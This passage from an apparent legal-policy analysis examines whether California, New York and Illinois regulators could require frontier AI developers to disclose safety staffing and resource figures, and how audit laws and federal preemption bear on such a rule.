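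Cal OES has a narrow power to make regulations. It can designate a federal incident reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and developers can then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. New York gave DIGIT the same power, but California has no equivalent of New York's section 1429. If Cal OES added a mandatory question about staffing to its reporting forms, a developer could challenge it as a regulation adopted without authority.

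The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, according to the digests reproduced by CalMatters. Legislators dropped that power, which would not have applied to the contents of disclosures. They kept a clause that bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, could not require resource figures.

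Adding a new item therefore requires a new statute. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, about when the first figures might appear under a New York rule. Newsom's November recommendations for further laws could be a starting point for such a bill, but he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to sign it.

If New York's DIGIT required developers to publish resource figures on their websites, Californians could read them too, though only New York could enforce the requirement.

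### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law, but with independent audits of safety compliance. These audits may bring an outsider closer to seeing a company's staffing records than anything in the California or New York laws.

A compliance audit normally compares what a company did with what it had to do. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two people will review every test before a model's release. The auditor could reasonably ask who the reviewers were and examine their work records, which might show that the same two people reviewed 300 tests in a week. If the framework promised only "appropriate review", the auditor might see the same records but would have more trouble finding a violation. The auditor would not need to calculate the company's safety spending in either case.

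Audits remain voluntary under California's two new laws, SB 813 on outside verification and AB 1405 on AI auditors. A developer that commissions one could still give its auditor access to information about resources. Internal controls work only if someone has time to operate them, so an auditor could reasonably ask for staff lists and computing records. The developer could also refuse and look for an auditor that requests less information.

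Under section 1429, DIGIT might be able to require developers to send it any safety audit they have already obtained for another state. Copying an existing report takes a company little effort, and the request would be easier to defend than a demand for new figures. The audits would show DIGIT whether auditors had noticed staffing problems, but they would not provide figures officials could compare across companies.

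### Federal efforts to override state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. The order did not cancel any state law, because an executive order can't repeal a state's statutes.

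The state laws were still in place a year later. On 27 November 2026, Crowell & Moring was telling clients that the RAISE Act would take effect on 1 January, and that the California, New York and Illinois laws together had created a de facto national standard. It also noted that public concern about AI had helped to elect large congressional majorities who promised federal legislation. Congress is therefore the more serious threat to a state resource rule, and much would depend on how it worded the override:

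- If Congress barred states from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a resource rule would fall along with most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53's own clause against local rules works in much the same way.
- If Congress barred only state duties that differ from federal ones or add to them, states might keep the parts of their laws that matched the federal text. A resource figure would survive only if the federal law required it too.
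- If Congress set a minimum and let states go further, the rule would survive.
- If Congress passed a law without mentioning state rules, courts would ask whether a company could obey both and whether the state rule obstructed the federal one. A company can usually report a number to New York without breaking a federal duty, so the rule would have a good chance.

It would not matter in any of these cases whether a New York regulation or a California statute required the figure, because valid federal law overrides both.

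The Justice Department or a developer could also sue over a resource rule, probably on compelled-speech grounds. New York would risk fairly little beyond the rule itself. The RAISE Act has a severability clause, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would stand, and a court that rejected only DIGIT's regulation would not need to strike down any of the statute. But the office would lose perhaps a year's work, which may be reason enough for a small staff to wait and see what Congress does.
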